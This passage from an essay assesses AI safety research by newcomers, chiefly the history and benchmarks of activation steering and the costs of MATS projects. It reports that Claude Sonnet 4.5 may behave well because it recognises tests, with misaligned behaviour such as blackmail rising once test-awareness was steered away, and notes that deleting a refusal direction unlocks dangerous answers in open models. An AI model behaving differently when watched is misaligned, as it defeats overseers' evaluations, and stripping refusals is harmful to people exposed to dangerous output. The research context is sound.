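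Readers could easily check and extend these results, because finding a vector took only a few minutes. The team had tried for about an hour to find a vector for speaking French and failed. A reader soon made one with a very short program, although the small GPT-2 model could barely write French. The team also reported that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" worked badly. Another reader compared the two methods without knowing which was which, and judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the pair 12 times. So it isn't clear that the subtraction mattered in this example, though the two tests may have used different settings.

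### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair of prompts is a crude way to isolate a concept. Image researchers ran into this problem years earlier, when they made a "smile vector" by subtracting the average for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones. If the smiling group had more women, the vector made faces more feminine as well as happier, so the two groups needed the same proportion of women.

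In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of examples, much as the beginner's exercise with happy and sad prompts does. In each pair, one example showed the target behaviour and the other its opposite, such as a factual answer and a made-up one. Accidental differences that vary randomly from pair to pair tend to cancel. What remains of them shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, so a hundred pairs should leave about a tenth as much as one pair. Averaging doesn't remove a difference that runs through the whole set, so if the factual answers are always shorter, the vector will partly represent length.

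Rimsky and colleagues, including Turner, tested the method on Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model trained to follow instructions. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, with a positive or negative strength, and measured the change in behaviour with multiple-choice questions. This test was more relevant to AI safety than making GPT-2 talk about weddings, because companies were releasing chat models to the public and had to worry about behaviour such as making things up.

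### Who did the work

The first version of the paper listed Turner, Lisa Thiergart and Ulisse Mini under SERI MATS, as MATS was then known. Turner was one of the programme's mentors, although the listing could suggest that all three were students. Turner had the idea for activation addition, designed many of the experiments and managed the team. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the work.

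The idea also grew out of an earlier project, in which Turner's group studied a small network that steered a mouse through a maze towards cheese. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the network ran, the mouse behaved much as if the cheese weren't there. Trying the same method on a language model was a natural next step for the group.

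The three people MATS lists as fellows had real but smaller parts in the GPT-2 work. Thiergart proposed and ran the experiments on where in a prompt to add the vector, and later helped manage the project. David Udell produced the sample texts and did much of the write-up, which the paper drew on. Mini handled the computing and ran experiments on a larger model that the team left out of the post. Monte MacDiarmid, whom MATS does not list as a fellow, produced the quantitative results.

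This looks much more like an experienced researcher's project with junior colleagues than a newcomer's own discovery, though the fellows probably helped Turner finish sooner and publish a more thorough account.

### What was new in 2023

Since at least 2020, researchers had been changing what language models write by altering their activations. That year, a team at Uber and elsewhere released Plug and Play Language Models, which used a separate classifier to push a model's activations towards a chosen topic or sentiment. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues added steering vectors to GPT-2. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model produce a particular sentence. They could change the sentiment of a text by adding and subtracting these vectors.

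Turner and colleagues credit this earlier work and claim a narrower advance. Subramani's method needs a new round of optimisation for every vector, while activation addition needs only two short runs of the model and a subtraction, so a researcher could try dozens of ideas in an afternoon. The success of activation addition was also a stronger hint about how language models work. An optimiser might find a vector that has the right effect by some obscure route, but subtraction should only work if the model already represents something like love or anger as a direction.

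Some machine learning researchers were unimpressed by the distinction. One objection was that taking an average is much like taking a single step of the optimisation that earlier methods used, so the work was a variation on a familiar idea. This seems mathematically fair, but it understates the practical difference, because a method that takes minutes instead of hours attracts people who would never have tried the slower one.

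Another team soon published much the same method. In June 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues released inference-time intervention, which makes a model's answers more truthful. They compared activations for true and false statements, used linear probes to find the parts of the model where the two differed most, and added a vector there. Their method needed dozens of examples instead of two prompts, and they applied it only to truthfulness. But Turner and colleagues describe it as similar and independently developed, and any reader could have applied it to other goals.

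In October of that year, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, which added several ways to find and use such vectors. The following May, Anthropic drew far more public attention to steering with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every reply. Anthropic's staff had used an SAE to find the direction for the bridge, then amplified it. The demonstration inspired a lot of further research on steering.

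### How much sooner the field got steering

Turner's team therefore deserves almost no credit for the general idea, which was at least a year old. The team probably brought the simple recipe forward by about a month, since Li's paper appeared so soon afterwards. Without the team's work, though, people might have seen Li's paper as a way to improve truthfulness and not as a general tool, and the gain would then be longer than a month.

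The team may have contributed most by making steering popular among people who work on AI safety. The post included code that let readers try their own vectors, and an early commenter called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. Rimsky's work followed directly from the post. Without it, some of these readers would have come across Li's paper that summer, but others might not have paid attention to steering until Zou's paper came out in October.

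It seems reasonable to estimate that the whole project sped up steering research by between two weeks and three months, though this is a judgement, as it was for SAEs. Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on steering. If there are about 100, which is the upper estimate for the number working on SAEs, the project saved between 50 and 300 researcher-months.

The newcomers' share of this is even harder to estimate. Turner and MacDiarmid would probably have published without the three fellows, but later and in less detail. If the fellows account for a quarter to a half of the acceleration, they saved about 12 to 150 researcher-months. That would offset the time spent on 4 to 50 three-month projects, a little less than the first estimate for the SAE paper.

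### Steering against other methods

The early results looked less impressive once the team tested steering against stronger methods. In the expanded version of the paper, Turner and colleagues reported the best known results at making text less toxic and at turning negative film reviews positive. They had withdrawn this claim by the version they prepared for ICLR 2025, after other researchers released better methods and the team ran more standardised tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

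| Test | No steering | Prompting | Activation addition | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity after prompts that tend to produce toxic text (lower is better) | 0.127 | – | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Toxicity after posts from the message board /pol/ (lower is better) | 0.323 | – | 0.305 | 0.205 |
| Positive reviews that the model continued negatively | 21% | 27% | 40% | 47% |
| Negative reviews that the model continued positively | 20% | 25% | 35% | 46% |

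Steering also made the text less fluent. The team measured this by how poorly another model predicted the text, so lower scores are better. On the /pol/ posts, steering raised the score from 19 to 48, while the best method slightly lowered it. On the film reviews, steering raised it from about 18 to 29. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this loss of fluency and describe their results on toxicity and sentiment as mixed.

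Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues built an even harder test, the benchmark *AxBench* (2025). They gave instructions to chat models from Google's Gemma 2 family and tried to make each reply include an unrelated concept, such as baseball. GPT-4o then scored every reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), which is 1.5 for scores of 2, 2 and 1. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method gets no credit for a reply that is all about baseball but ignores the instruction.

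Prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2, and SAEs averaged 0.165. Wu's team also made a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another, much as Rimsky and colleagues did, and it averaged 0.239. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had doubted in 2023 that steering vectors added much to ordinary prompting, and was right for this kind of task.

This seems to conflict with the film reviews, where steering did better than prompting. The difference may be partly due to the models. Companies train chat models to follow instructions, so asking one to mention baseball usually works. Older models had no such training. In one of Turner's earlier tests, on a 2022 Meta model called OPT, prompting actually raised toxicity from 0.134 to 0.200, while steering lowered it to 0.112. As models got better at doing what people asked, a major reason for steering them disappeared.

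The subtraction method did much better at another task in *AxBench*, detecting whether a text contains a given concept, where it beat every other method. The same vector may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model than for controlling it.

### The reply to AxBench

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that Wu's team had underrated SAEs. To steer with an SAE, a researcher must know which of its directions represents the concept, and Wu's team had relied on labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They looked for directions that were active on posts with one tag and inactive on the rest, and kept the 50 best matches from each site.

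Steering with these directions worked far better than it had for Wu's team. On several of the sites, it scored close to what Wu's team had reported for LoRA, a common way to retrain a model by adding a small number of weights. Bad labels had apparently caused much of the earlier failure.

However, the comparison favored SAEs in two ways. Wu's team had used one strength for all concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best strength for each direction. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only concepts for which they had found a good direction, whereas a person who wants to steer a model usually has a particular concept in mind and can't swap it for an easier one. The new concepts may also have been simpler in general, because prompting scored higher on them too. Prompting still beat SAEs.

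Their paper suggests that low scores in *AxBench* can come from how researchers set up a method as well as from the method itself. It doesn't rehabilitate contrastive steering vectors, because they didn't test any on the new concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also noticed cases in which GPT-4o gave a reply zero for a concept it clearly included. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products. They think it is mainly useful in research, where it can confirm that a direction has the effect its label suggests.

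Cost also matters in choosing between SAEs and contrastive vectors. The computing for the public Gemma SAEs used in these experiments would probably have cost more than $200,000 at cloud prices. A student can make a contrastive vector for almost nothing, because it takes only a few runs of the model on short texts.

### Testing Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best evidence that steering is useful comes from a safety test in 2025. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail. The rate of such behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested.

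Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a vector for this awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them, and DeepMind's researchers could not think of any other method they would expect to beat steering here.

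Telling a model in a prompt that it is not being tested may well make it suspicious. Retraining would need realistic examples, which are hard to produce because the model can often detect text written by another language model. Steering avoids both problems. It also suits a company testing its own model, since it requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary customers don't have.

The 8% figure needs some caution. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* separates scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave from longer conversations with an automated auditor. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that steering made the model mention being in a test much less often, but misaligned behaviour increased only in some cases. The vector might also have contained something besides awareness of tests. If the prompt about a test also had a more wholesome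 tone than the other prompt, subtracting the difference could have directly made the model behave worse. Google DeepMind raise this possibility and think it unlikely, but the "smile vector" had the same weakness.

Even so, the result was valuable. A company was about to release a leading model, its tests had stopped being informative, and a simple technique recovered some of the missing information. Most newcomer projects have no comparable result. DeepMind's researchers add that the technique used the model's internals without explaining them, since nobody had to work out how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. On that view, steering is a success for people with interpretability skills more than for mechanistic interpretability as it is usually defined.

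### What steering is worth now

Steering has not solved the problem of models that recognise tests. In its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. This awareness has had modest effects on its behaviour so far. If the awareness keeps growing, laboratories will need a way to measure how a model behaves without it, and steering is one of the few methods available.

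It is harder to say how far they can rely on steering. In 2025 researchers tested two related techniques, which extract a vector from a model's activations on worked examples, on many models that the inventors had not used. The results varied widely, and a method that worked well on one family of models could fail on another. A vector that works on one Claude model may therefore need careful checking before anyone trusts it on the next. Turner's team had also never examined how steering affects a model's reasoning, which matters more now that models reason at length before they answer.

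The technique can also do harm. Google DeepMind point to research showing that chat models rely largely on a single direction in their activations to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who can run a model on their own computers can remove that direction, and the model will then answer many requests it would otherwise refuse. Developers of open models now have to assume people will do this.

Steering is generally a poor substitute for prompting, though it is useful for a few jobs that prompting can't do. Unlike most research ideas from 2023, it still matters to leading laboratories. But the Sonnet 4.5 test adds very little to what the newcomers contributed, because it took place more than two years after Turner's post. Anthropic would almost certainly still have had the method in 2025 even if it had arrived three months later in 2023.

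Much of the research in between tried to control topics, tone or style, which a good prompt now usually does better. If half of the work on steering was worth doing, as we assumed for SAEs, the newcomers' share would offset the time spent on 2 to 25 three-month projects.

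## Pricing the researchers' time

The estimates for both successes compare researcher-months with researcher-months. They leave out the money a project takes, the hours an experienced researcher spends supervising it, and anything better the participant could have done. With those included, the cost of a project is:

cost = cash + staff time + (mentor's hours × value per hour) + (value of participant's time − stipend)

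The stipend is already part of the cash, so the last term subtracts it to avoid counting it twice.

### The cost of one MATS project

MATS told donors that putting one scholar through the programme cost about $35,000, excluding staff time. The main expenses are the stipend, housing, office space, food, travel and computing. In winter 2023–24 the stipend was $30 an hour, or $12,000 for ten full-time weeks. Adding one more scholar to that round cost only $22,400, probably because MATS already had its office and events.

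Other figures are fairly close. Kidd, who helps run MATS, was still asking donors for $35,000 per scholar for summer 2025. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* records two grants totalling $3,382,029 for two rounds. If each round had about 60 scholars, that is about $28,000 per scholar from only one of the programme's funders.

MATS also had eight full-time staff and ran two rounds a year, so each scholar took up about 0.8 months of staff time. At an assumed $150,000 a year per staff member, that adds $10,000 per scholar.

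Mentoring is harder to price. Scholars in the winter 2023–24 round reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them, or 30 hours over ten weeks. MATS estimated the value of an hour from answers about research managers, the staff who checked in with scholars every week. Scholars and mentors said how large a grant they would have accepted in place of the managers' help, and how many productive hours that help had gained them. Dividing the grant by the hours gave $690 an hour for the average mentor and $160 for the average scholar.

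These prices are rough, because research managers also gave career advice and emotional support, which people may value without gaining any hours. The scholars' price also depends on how it is calculated. Together, the scholars valued the help at $95,810 and gained about 1,200 hours, which works out to only $80 an hour. The same calculation for mentors gives about $680 an hour, close to the original figure.

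| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 400 hours at $30 | $12,000 |
| Housing, office, food, travel and computing | Rest of the $35,000 | $23,000 |
| Programme staff | 0.8 months at an assumed $150,000 a year | $10,000 |
| Mentor | 30 hours at $690 | $21,000 |
| Participant's time beyond the stipend | 400 hours at $80, less $12,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **$86,000** |

A ten-week project by one scholar costs about $86,000, or $118,000 if the scholar's time is worth $160 an hour. Adding one project to a round that is going ahead anyway costs about $63,000, assuming it needs no more staff. At $86,000 each, the 44 to 110 interpretability projects at MATS cost between $3.8 million and $9.5 million in total.

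Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates from a database of grants that funding an AI safety researcher for a year costs about $80,000. At that rate, the $45,000 in cash and staff time for one MATS project would fund a researcher for almost seven months.

Other formats are much cheaper for the funder. AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into teams with a mentor for a few weeks, planned to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on roughly 100 people, or $600 to $3,000 each. ARENA covers travel and accommodation for four to five weeks and pays no stipend. But the participants' time is still a cost, even when the funder doesn't pay for it. At $80 an hour, five weeks at ARENA take $16,000 worth of a person's time, and a two-day hackathon takes $6,400 worth of a five-person team's time.

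Researchers' time can be valuable even when their stipend is low. MATS alumni said they would have taken part for $2,160 a month on average, and 35% would have come for no stipend. Those answers help a programme set its stipend, but they reflect how much people wanted to attend. Someone willing to come for free might have done very valuable work elsewhere.

### Experienced researchers' attention

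Few people can supervise this work well, so a funder can't simply buy more mentoring at $690 an hour. With one more scholar, 95% of the mentors in winter 2023–24 would have made less progress on their own projects, and 20% would also have had less time for their other scholars.

When mentors have so few hours, supervising one project means giving up whatever else they would have done with the time. Suppose a mentor has 90 hours in a round, enough for three scholars. If the third project is weak, its cost includes the value of the best project the mentor turned away, which may be far more than $21,000.

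Money was a limit as well as mentors' time. That winter, MATS couldn't afford all the scholars its mentors wanted. The supply of willing mentors also grew, and 78 people applied to mentor in the winter 2024–25 round. However, mentors differ a lot in how much they help. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni, the mentors who had added least were generally those with little time or experience.

Mentoring can also help mentors' own research. MATS asked mentors what was the biggest thing that had happened only because they mentored, and one answered "the whole line of steering vectors", along with the earlier work on mazes. That mentor would probably give the fellows more credit for steering than the quarter to a half assumed earlier, though people tend to be generous about a programme they have chosen to work with. The answer was also unusual. Far fewer mentors said the programme had advanced their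 own research agenda than had expected it to.

Mentors estimated that the winter round had made them 18% better at mentoring on average, and one thought it had sped up their progress as a mentor by three to six months. Even a failed project can therefore improve the supervision of later ones.

Unsupervised projects use none of these hours, which is the main reason they are cheap, but so far they have produced no hits.

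### Segerie's case about beginners

In the 2023 post that led to the exchange with Richard Ngo, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that too many junior researchers were working on interpretability. At ARENA that June, 14 of the 16 final projects were about it. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie added that the interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into, and that people who tried and failed often lost motivation. Segerie admitted steering too many students towards the subject, and wanted more people to work on other areas, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and the technical side of regulation.

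These figures are good evidence that beginners were concentrated in one subject, at least in the programmes Segerie knew. But the hackathon ratio can mislead because it compares the size of events, not total attendance. If Apart Research held as many interpretability hackathons as others, interpretability attracted 76% of all participants. If only one hackathon in four was about interpretability, the share was 51%.

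The figures don't show how much value was lost. For that, we would need to know how many people would have worked on something else, and how much more valuable that work would have been:

lost value = people diverted × (value of their best alternative − value of their interpretability work)

Somebody who spent a weekend at an interpretability event might have stayed at home if it had been about benchmarks, in which case no benchmark work was lost. The 14 projects at ARENA were coursework and took little time, so even a large difference in value per month between interpretability and other work would add up to little.

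MATS offers better evidence of an excess of interpretability work, because its staff see research on many subjects and have to choose among them. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37% of the talks at the end of the winter 2023–24 round, and the staff planned to move some of its places to evaluations, control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do), and scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check).

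The choice affects the whole field because MATS is large relative to it. MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers. If 37% of 60 scholars work on mechanistic interpretability in each of two rounds a year, that is about 44 people a year, or almost 9% of the field.

Even so, this was a judgement about the right mix, not a measurement of lost value. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similar trouble in 2025. It thought curiosity-driven science attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it, but found it hard to tell whether too many people were trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

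Segerie later reviewed the post and conceded that some of its claims had become incorrect. Progress in interpretability had come to look more feasible because of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and representation engineering. But Segerie still thought the post was right about what the community should prioritise.

This position is consistent. Even if an interpretability project turns out to be worth three units instead of one, someone who chooses it over a regulation project worth five gives up two. But nobody has established that the regulation project is worth five. Segerie acknowledged to Ngo that the original post had not made the positive case for governance work, so readers who rank the alternatives differently have little reason to accept Segerie's conclusion.

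### What participants would otherwise have done

In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, MATS responded to critics who feared that programmes like its own bring more people into building AI. It argued that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway, because the typical scholar was already a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates.

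If that is right, then to someone who cares mainly about AI safety, little may be lost when a student spends the summer on a failed interpretability project instead of improving an image generator. MATS went further and guessed that one more typical scholar working on safety does more good than five to ten typical researchers do harm by making AI more capable.

Scholars' own answers fit this only partly. At the start of the winter 2023–24 round, 21% expected that they would otherwise have worked at a technology company outside AI safety, and 13% that they would have taken classes. But 24% expected that they would have done independent safety research without a mentor, and another 13% with one. The programme therefore replaced other safety research for more than a third of the scholars, although MATS probably offered better support.

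The argument also doesn't justify choosing interpretability over other subjects. A scholar who spent ten weeks at MATS on interpretability could have spent them there on evaluations, with the same stipend and office. A defender of the interpretability projects has to compare them with that alternative, since comparing them with an image generator is too easy a test.

People who would have become machine learning researchers anyway would have learned many of the same skills elsewhere, which also weakens the case for training. One of the alumni thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

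### The projects as training

Training is nevertheless the most common defence of these projects. An ARENA organiser, replying to Segerie, described the final projects as engineering practice. The organiser added that, by the end of the course, some participants had a higher opinion of interpretability and others a lower one, but they had much more consistently become more positive about technical safety research as a whole. The course does not seem to have committed people to the subject of their project.

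ARENA still judged itself this way in 2025. Its four aims were to find good participants, teach them machine learning skills, introduce them to the AI safety community and speed up their move into the field. Research results were not among them. According to an account of an earlier round, four of the 33 participants had moved straight into AI safety jobs and 24 were actively looking for them.

Similarly, a commenter on an open letter to MATS had the impression that people often took projects from Nanda's list to build their skills, much as students in older sciences spend years on toy problems that no serious researcher would choose. Someone replied that this assumes the listed problems are easier than, for example, testing the predictions of existing theories of neural networks, and wasn't sure whether anybody had checked.

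If the projects are training, they should be judged less by their results and more by the participants' later careers. The best-known evidence on those careers is the 2024 survey of MATS alumni. Of the 72 people who answered, 78% were working on AI alignment, 49% as employees or interns and 29% independently. One person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable. MATS first published this figure as 7%, but corrected it because two of the people counted had not finished the programme in the period covered.

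About half had applied for a job and got past the first interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. MATS had improved the research or technical skills of 49% and had given 38% credentials that employers could recognise.

The survey also asked about publications, and 78% of respondents said their work would "possibly" or "probably" not have come out without MATS. Another 14% thought the programme had brought publication forward by one to six months, and 10% by more than six. Unfortunately, the headline figure combines "possibly" with "probably", so it could include both someone who saw a 20% chance that the work would not have come out and someone who saw a 90% chance.

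More than half of the alumni did not answer, so the true share working on alignment is uncertain. The 78% of respondents amounts to about 56 of the roughly 157 alumni. If none of those who did not answer were working on alignment, the share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. The true share is probably somewhere in the middle, because people who have left a field are less likely to fill in its surveys.

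A later survey gives some idea of how large this bias can be. In 2025, MATS heard from 123 alumni, ten of whom had last taken part in the winter 2023–24 round or its extension. All ten had published something, but among the fellows from that period whose publications MATS looked up, only 65% had. If the ten were a random sample of those fellows, the chance that all of them had published would be about 1%. MATS describes the survey as skewed towards successful alumni and treats the answers as an upper limit on its own impact.

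In the same survey, increased skill was the most common answer to how MATS helps, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. If a reference gets one applicant a job that would otherwise have gone to someone just as good, the applicant gains a lot but the field gains almost nothing. So the benefit to participants probably overstates the benefit to research.

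### The missing comparison group

None of these figures show what the same people would have done without MATS. The programme selects ambitious people who already want to work on AI safety, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. When surveyed about what they would have done otherwise, they can only guess.

Kidd thinks MATS should be compared with a junior researcher who finds funding, moves to a research hub and hopes to meet a mentor. Kidd notes that many rejected applicants are very capable researchers or engineers, and some have presumably taken that route. Somebody could follow those who narrowly missed a place and see how many are doing safety research three years later.

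Nanda's stream is especially well suited to this comparison because all 30 participants did the same month of training before ten went on to the full programme. Nanda chose the ten mostly based on a short project, so comparing them with the best of the other 20 would help separate the effect of the full programme from that of talent and interest. A researcher would have to combine several rounds, because one is too small. Even if 80% of the ten and 50% of the 20 were still in the field, the difference would be less than two standard errors.

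Arb Research did something closer to this for AI Safety Camp, whose organisers had commissioned the study. It looked up 101 participants from three camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety afterwards but not before. It then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9% of the 101) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. Its overall estimate was 5% to 10%.

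Surveys gave a much wider range. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If none of the other participants would have said so, the rate among all 249 was 1.6%.

The 7.9% figure makes the training defence fairly plausible. In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, training could close the gap if one participant in ten went on to do a little over two years of research they would not otherwise have done. At a rate of 7.9%, each would need to do about two years and nine months, which isn't much for somebody who has changed careers. But the camps covered many subjects, so the figure supports short supervised projects in AI safety generally rather than interpretability projects in particular.

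Arb Research's central estimates for AI Safety Camp were $12,000 to $30,000 for each person who would not otherwise have joined the field. The cost for MATS is harder to estimate because Arb Research couldn't find what share of MATS scholars would not otherwise have joined. At $45,000 in cash and staff time per scholar, MATS would pay about $570,000 per new researcher if that share were 7.9%, as at AI Safety Camp, and $90,000 if it were 50%. MATS may also do more to improve researchers who would have joined anyway, which these figures leave out.

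### Whether other subjects would teach as much

Interpretability has advantages for beginners because experiments on small models are cheap and can take minutes. A student has to write code, form a hypothesis and test it, all within a few weeks.

Google DeepMind's team thinks the skills researchers gain are useful well beyond the field. It lists working with a model's internals, investigating one puzzling behaviour in depth, and weighing several explanations when nobody knows the right answer. Experience with model internals is specific to this kind of research, and Anthropic needed it for its steering test on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

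The other skills are more general. The team says that scientific habits are not unique to interpretability, and suspects that safety researchers who like experiments were more drawn to the field. If so, some of them had these habits before they started. Writing a test for a dangerous capability, or trying to break a model's safeguards, would also have given these students practice in coding and running experiments.

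Those subjects may be better at teaching students to tell whether a project has succeeded. An attempt to break a safeguard either works or fails, but interpretability often gives no such clear result. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written discussion between researchers, one participant points out that a neuron that responds to French text could be doing something nobody understands that just happens to come up in French. A beginner could easily label it a "French neuron", stop there, and think the project had succeeded.

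The same discussion suggests that interpretability might be good practice for other work even if it does little for safety directly. That could well be true, but nobody seems to have compared the later work of people who trained in different subjects. By the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS round, scholars rated their technical skills about 1.5 points higher out of ten, but MATS did not break this down by subject.

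The training newcomers receive can therefore justify some interpretability projects, especially for people who will go on to work with model internals. It doesn't justify giving interpretability half the places in a programme, because beginners could learn most of the same things while working on something else.

### How a success draws people in

A successful project can also draw researchers away from other work, because more people take up a method once they see that it works. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and came to think that the field had over-invested in them. The team refers to the "enormous research effort" that went into them.

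We have no figure for the effort spent on SAEs, but we can estimate it roughly. If the number of people working on them grew steadily from almost none in October 2023 to between 50 and 100 by March 2025, the field spent between 35 and 71 researcher-years on them in those 17 months. The 44 to 110 interpretability projects at MATS took only 11 to 28 researcher-years of participants' time. So one success was probably followed by more work than went into all the MATS projects, including the failures.

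Beginners also took up the method quickly. Nanda was teaching SAEs by the training month before the winter 2023–24 round, and Anthropic's October 2023 paper was on the reading list. This was sensible at the time because the results were exciting and students could reproduce them cheaply, but many other people had the same reasons to work on SAEs.

A simple model shows how sensible choices can add up to a bad result. Suppose the total value of the work on a method is 20 times the square root of the number of people working on it, and each person would produce 2 units of value elsewhere.

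| People working on the method | Total value | Value per person | What they would produce elsewhere | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 6.7 | 18 | 42 |
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| 49 | 140 | 2.9 | 98 | 42 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 200 | 0 |

The best number of people is 25. But a newcomer who sees 25 people producing 4 units each will expect to do better there than elsewhere, and so will the next one. If everyone reasons from the average, people will keep arriving until there are 100 of them and the whole gain from the discovery is gone. Each newcomer's work still looks as good as anyone else's, because the loss comes from overlap with other people's work.

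Real research differs from this model in two opposing ways. Early researchers may build tools that make later work easier, so the value per person can rise for a while. But people don't leave as soon as a method gives disappointing results, because they have learned its techniques and may have promised a paper to a funder or supervisor.

The newcomers' responsibility for this use of researchers' time, like their credit, depends on what would have happened without their paper. If it only brought the work on SAEs forward by between a week and two months, it would be unfair to blame them for all the crowding that followed. But they may have influenced students more than the large laboratories, because students could afford to copy their work.

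A beginner choosing a project should ask how many others are about to do the same thing. In late 2022, hardly anyone was training SAEs on language models, so a student who tried it was doing work that few others would have done, and gave up little to do it. Two years later, a student with the same skills had better tools and clearer instructions, but dozens of people were already looking for the same improvements.

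## Estimating the harm done by weak results

When dozens of people look for the same improvements, they publish dozens of reports, many of them weak, wrong or redundant. The formula for net value subtracts this noise as *Z*, which we have set to zero in the worked examples so far. Nobody seems to have measured *Z* for interpretability, but we can roughly estimate some of its parts.

### Three costs and how to measure them

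Weak reports take up the time of people who read and check them. They do more harm when somebody builds a project on a false finding. They can also make useful reports easier to miss.

Reading time is the easiest of these to measure. Forums record visits, and readers could be surveyed on how long they spent and whether they learned anything. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) already gives a figure for checking time. Three researchers checked 30 pieces of interpretability research by rerunning the code and testing whether the findings held elsewhere. Each check took 2.2 hours on average, and often more than 3.35 hours when humans had written the code.

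Suppose each of 1,000 newcomer reports has 50 readers who spend 15 minutes on it and one person who spends 2.2 hours checking it. That comes to 14,700 hours, or about 92 working months. The newcomers in the earlier example spent 3,000 months on their projects, so reading and checking add about 3% to that time, and some of the reading was useful.

Wasted follow-up work takes more effort to trace. Somebody could collect findings that later proved false, look up who had reused them, and ask those people how many weeks of their work depended on the mistake. Most false findings probably lead to no further work. But if 100 people spend two months on one, they waste 200 researcher-months, more than twice the total time spent reading. The harm from weak results can therefore be heavy-tailed too, with a few influential mistakes causing most of it.

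Of the three harms, good work going unnoticed is the hardest to measure because it leaves little trace. Experts could rate a random sample of old reports without seeing the authors' names or citation counts, then check how many of the good ones had hardly any readers. Alternatively, a newsletter could feature a random half of the reports its editors liked and compare how much follow-up work each half received. If weak results delay a success like those in the earlier example by two months, the loss is 200 researcher-months. This could easily be the largest of the three harms, and it has the least evidence.

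### How many positive findings are true

The amount of wasted follow-up work depends on how many positive findings are false. Let *h* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, *s* the chance that a study detects a true effect, and *f* the chance that a false one passes anyway. Then:

share of positive findings that are true = *hs* ÷ (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their studies detect 60% of true effects, they find 60. If 5% of the 900 false hypotheses also test positive, that adds 45 false findings, so 57% of the positive findings are true. If loose analysis raises that 5% to 20%, there are 180 false findings, and 25% of the positive findings are true.

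| Situation | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful analysis | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Loose analysis | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Careful analysis, but 20% of hypotheses are true | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Careful analysis, but studies detect only 20% of true effects | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| Loose analysis, and studies detect only 20% of true effects | 20 | 180 | 10% |

The chance of a false positive can rise from 5% to 20% without fraud. A student who tries four independent layers, prompts or measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 19% chance of getting at least one. With five, the chance is 23%. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) lists this kind of flexible analysis among the reasons that false results get published and fail to replicate, along with selective reporting and studies too small to detect much.

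A weekend project may have several of these problems at once, since the team has little data and no time for a second test. That would put it near the bottom row, but nobody has measured *h*, *s* or *f* for interpretability, and it would be hard to do so from published reports. When Bai and colleagues looked for inconsistencies between claims and evidence, the most common was that the researchers hadn't shown their result to be statistically significant.

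To convert these shares into lost time, suppose one false finding in ten leads somebody to spend three months building on it. False findings then waste about 14 researcher-months under careful analysis and 54 under loose analysis. Checking all 240 positive findings from the loose version, at 2.2 hours each, would take a little over three months, so it would save more time than it takes even if it prevented only a tenth of the waste. However, rerunning the same code on the same data exposes mistakes but not results that arose by chance, which somebody can catch only by collecting new data.

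### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

An error can also spread through a field when everybody uses the same measure and nobody checks how it scores something meaningless. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran such a check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, testing whether the usual scores would fall if the language model had never learned anything.

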